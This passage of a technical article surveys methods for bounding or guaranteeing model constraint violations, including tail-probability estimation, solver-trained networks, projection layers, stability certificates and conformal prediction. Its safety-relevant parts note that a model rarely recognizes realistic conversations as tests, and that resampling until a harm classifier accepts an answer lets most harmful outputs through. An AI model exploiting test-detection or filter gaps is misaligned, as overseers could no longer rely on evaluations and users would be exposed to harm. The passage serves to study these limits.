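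Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test or real use. It labeled 99–100% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones.

Simulation will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A deliberate search might find it, as Redwood's contractors found failures that random sampling rarely produced. However, the time a search takes can't be used to estimate how often the failure will occur in normal use.

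Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine search with probability estimation. They draw random prompts from a defined distribution, keep the share with the worst responses, generate more prompts whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. They then multiply the shares to estimate the probability that a random prompt from the original distribution causes a failure. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the last group cross the failure threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

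The method can estimate the probability of a failure from as few as 200 responses. So far, Eshra and colleagues have applied it to excessively long and repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and the prompts are artificial strings of words. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

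## Constraints built into the model or checked on each input

Tests can put an upper bound on how often a model breaks a constraint, but guaranteeing that the constraint holds on a particular input requires a proof, such as the one behind randomized smoothing. If developers can write the constraint as a formula, they can build a model whose outputs satisfy it on every input in a stated domain, including inputs unlike any in the training set.

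### Training with a constraint solver

In *SaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2021) train linear models using a constraint solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Suppose the model is ax + b and its output must be positive for every x from 0 to 1. No list of examples covers every x, but a solver can reduce the requirement to two conditions on the parameters, b > 0 and a + b > 0. Any model that meets both satisfies the constraint on the whole interval.

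Giving the solver the whole training set was too slow beyond a few dozen examples. SaDe therefore works through small batches:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether each parameter should go up or down.
2. Define a box of possible new parameters that extends from the current ones in those directions.
3. Have the solver find parameters in the box that satisfy the formal rule everywhere and fit as many of the batch's labels as possible.

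*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) extends the method to neural networks. A solver can't handle the formula for a whole network, so it sets only the weights of the last layer, which is linear. Gradient descent trains the other layers.

The solver also needs limits on the values that can reach the last layer, and interval arithmetic provides them. If two inputs lie between 0 and 1, for example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must give a value between −1 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every number that enters the last layer. The solver then enforces the rule for all combinations of values in those ranges, which is stricter than necessary because some combinations never occur. Each gradient step on the earlier layers can break the guarantee, so the method keeps only networks saved before that step.

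DeepSaDe satisfied the rule on 100% of examples in all five test tasks. The baselines in the table are networks trained with a penalty for violations, except on the digits task, where the baseline was trained without one.

| Task and rule | Baseline satisfies the rule | DeepSaDe performance | Baseline performance | DeepSaDe training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses: total below income, going out below 5% of income | 93.5% | error of 38.4 | error of 30.5 | 451 times baseline |
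| Loans: none for applicants with a low income and no credit history | 100% | 80.0% correct | 80.2% correct | 10 times baseline |
| Music: Beatles songs are rock or pop | 99.97% | 80.1% correct | 82.5% correct | 65 times baseline |
| Four handwritten digits: sum above 10 | 88.0% | 6.6% fully correct | 23.9% fully correct | 71 times baseline |
| Sushi preferences: a coherent ranking | 100% | 11.1% fully correct | 4.1% fully correct | 59 times baseline |

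Goyal and colleagues report an overall slowdown of 10 to 500 times. The expense network took about 28 hours to train, compared with four minutes for its baseline. DeepSaDe was much less accurate on the digits but better on the sushi rankings. In the sushi task, a penalty large enough to enforce the rule overwhelmed the rest of the loss. The differences for loans and music were not statistically significant.

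Despite their high satisfaction rates, the baselines could break the constraints on inputs close to the examples. The music baseline broke the rule on only 0.03% of songs, but for 42% of songs a verification program could construct a violation by changing each feature by at most a tenth of its range. For household expenses, it could do so for 97% of the examples. DeepSaDe rules out such violations, but only within the stated domain. By default, the limits of that domain are the smallest and largest values in the training data, so the guarantee does not cover a household with a higher income than any in the data.

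### Output layers that correct each prediction

Developers can also check each prediction and correct it if it breaks the rule. In the earlier experiments with linear models, Goyal and colleagues replaced any forbidden answer with the highest-scoring permitted one. For loans and music, this worked as well as SaDe without the slower training. Expense predictions are harder to correct because there are many ways to bring a total below a household's income.

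A **projection layer** settles this by choosing a permitted output close to the original prediction. Suppose a household has an income of 10, spends y₁ on rent and y₂ on going out, and must satisfy

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 10 and y₂ ≤ 0.5

The network predicts (10, 2). The nearest point with a total of exactly 10 is (9, 1), which still breaks the limit on going out. The nearest point with y₂ = 0.5 is (10, 0.5), which breaks the limit on the total. Of the three points considered, only (9.5, 0.5), which meets both limits exactly, is permitted, so the layer returns it.

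*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure for any number of linear constraints, which may change with the input. If a prediction breaks a constraint, the layer computes a candidate for each relevant combination of constraints, discards those that break any other constraint, and returns the remaining candidate closest to the prediction. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate remains whenever a permitted output exists. A second trained network can move a candidate along the edge of the permitted region to improve the prediction.

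This guarantee does not depend on the training data. Even a network with random weights would satisfy the constraints, although its predictions would be useless. Distribution shift can't break the guarantee as long as the layer receives the correct limits for each input. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since m constraints can produce up to 2^m − 1 combinations. With 20 constraints on 20 outputs, that is more than a million candidates.

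*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing combinations by approximating the projection in repeated steps. In one test, a network had to move a point within a square toward a target outside it, without letting the point leave the square. From 1,000 random starting points, the network always met the constraints to within 0.001, and its objective value averaged about 0.02% above the optimum. Networks trained with penalties either broke the constraints or, with a larger penalty, chose worse paths. Πnet requires a convex set of permitted outputs, and because it stops after a fixed number of steps, its outputs can slightly violate the constraints.

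Nonlinear constraints are harder still. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly replaces such constraints with linear approximations and moves the output toward satisfying them. The paper proves that this reduces the violation below any chosen tolerance under certain conditions, one of which is that the procedure can't get stuck while a violation remains. The constraint y² ≥ 1 fails this condition because the slope of y² is zero at y = 0, so the procedure has no direction to move in, although both 1 and −1 satisfy the constraint.

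### Proof over a region and proof from a sample

A projection layer corrects one output at a time, but some constraints concern how a network's outputs across a whole region relate to one another. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train networks to certify that a system with random disturbances, such as a pendulum or an aircraft, will reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. The network assigns a number V(x) to each state x, with four constraints:

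- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- At all other states outside the goal, V decreases on average as the system moves.

Since V starts at or below 1 and decreases on average, it reaches β with probability at most 1/β. The system therefore reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% for β = 20.

Kong and colleagues offer two ways to enforce the constraints. One divides the region into cells and uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the worst violation in each. Training reduces these bounds and splits the cells where violations remain possible. Once every bound is zero, the constraints hold at every state in the region.

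The other method draws random states and solves for the last layer's weights so that the constraints hold at every sampled state. With the earlier layers fixed, this is a convex problem, so a scenario bound limits the share of states that may violate the constraints. The table compares the two methods on one family of test systems, using a million sampled states and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| Dimensions of the system | Time for proof over all cells | Number of cells | Time with sampled states | States that may violate the constraints |
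|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 607 | 92 seconds | 0.013% |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 | 93 seconds | 0.013% |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 10 | not attempted | – | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

The proof over cells becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions because the number of cells can grow exponentially. Sampling scales much better, but its guarantee is weaker than the small percentages suggest, because they apply to randomly drawn states and a moving system does not visit states at random. If the system's usual path crosses the violating set, the safety argument fails. Kong and colleagues therefore claim the safety probability only on the condition that the constraints also hold inside that set.

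The cell method can train a controller along with its certificate. For a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, this took about 23 hours and proved that the modeled aircraft has a 95% chance of moving safely from near-hover to forward flight. The proof applies to the equations that describe the aircraft, so it doesn't cover a real aircraft that behaves differently.

### Conformal prediction and average coverage

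In many problems, nobody can check the constraint when the model makes its prediction. A doctor may want to give a range that contains the patient's eventual response to a drug, but that response is not yet known. **Conformal prediction** makes such ranges wide enough to be right with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version:

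1. Fit a model μ to part of the data.
2. Compute the error |y − μ(x)| on each of n held-out examples.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
4. For a new input x, predict the range from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

With 99 held-out examples and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range therefore contains the true value with probability at least 95%, whatever the model or the distribution.

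This probability is an average over held-out samples as well as new inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a formula for how much coverage varies from one held-out sample to another. With 99 held-out examples, coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

The average over inputs can hide large differences between groups. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the average target if they were right often enough for everyone else. For example, if 4% of patients are under 25, ranges that are right for 99% of older patients are right for about 95% of patients overall.

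### Why no method can guarantee coverage at each input

A patient would want 95% coverage for people with exactly their own characteristics. Let C(x) be the range that a method predicts for input x. **Conditional coverage** requires

P(y is in C(x), given x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution and almost every x. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this for continuous inputs. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, any method with this guarantee produces ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input value whose own probability is zero. If an input includes an exact weight, for instance, every possible value has probability zero.

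Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Choose any input x and any outcome y, however absurd, such as a fall in blood pressure of 1,000 units.
2. Change the distribution slightly. With a tiny probability ε, replace the usual draw with exactly this pair.
3. Under the changed distribution, anyone with input x has outcome y, because x otherwise has probability zero. The guarantee covers every distribution, so C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
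4. The chance that n training examples include the added pair is at most nε. With n = 1,000 and ε of one in a billion, this is at most one in a million, so the method almost always receives data that could equally have come from the original distribution.
5. The method must therefore include y almost as often under the original distribution. Letting ε shrink to zero gives a probability of at least 1 − α there too.

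Since x and y were arbitrary, the range must contain each possible outcome with probability at least 95%. A method could do as well by ignoring the data and returning all possible numbers 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise. This holds even if the true distribution is smooth and simple, because the method must allow for a rare exception missing from the sample. The one-parameter problem was hard for the same reason.

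A weaker requirement is 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method can achieve this with 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But this makes the ranges much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them much narrower than this when inputs are continuous.

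Developers can guarantee 95% coverage within each of several groups chosen in advance by computing a separate q from each group's held-out examples. A group with fewer than 19 held-out examples gets an infinite range. Barber and colleagues also get useful ranges for richer collections of groups whose VC dimension is small compared with the amount of data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explores another compromise.

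The theorem is consistent with the guarantees from solvers and projection layers, because in those methods the developer supplies the rule and the model doesn't have to learn from data which outputs are permitted.

### When nobody can write the constraint down

Many important constraints have no such rule. One example from Goyal and colleagues is that a vehicle must stop if an object appears in front of it. They left such cases out of their experiments because finding the object in the camera's pixels is itself a prediction. Suppose a separate detector reports objects, and the driving network provably stops the car whenever the detector reports one. If the detector misses one object in 1,000, the car won't stop for that object, even though the network satisfies its rule on every input.

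Developers can guarantee that a language model never gives an answer that contains a listed phrase or exceeds a set length by checking each answer before releasing it. Harmlessness is harder to check, because the same dangerous instructions can take countless forms and no known formula identifies them all.

Developers can instead train a classifier to recognize harmful answers and block every answer it rejects. This guarantees only that the classifier accepted every answer the user receives. The classifier has its own violation probability, which developers can estimate with held-out tests. For example, Redwood's injury classifier still accepted some sentences that described injuries.

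How often users get harmful answers also depends on what the system does after a rejection. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of harmful answers and accepts all harmless ones, and that 99.9% of the model's answers to a particular prompt are harmful. If the system refuses after one rejection, the user gets a harmful answer about 1% of the time. If it keeps generating answers until the classifier accepts one, about 91% of the answers it releases for that prompt are harmful.
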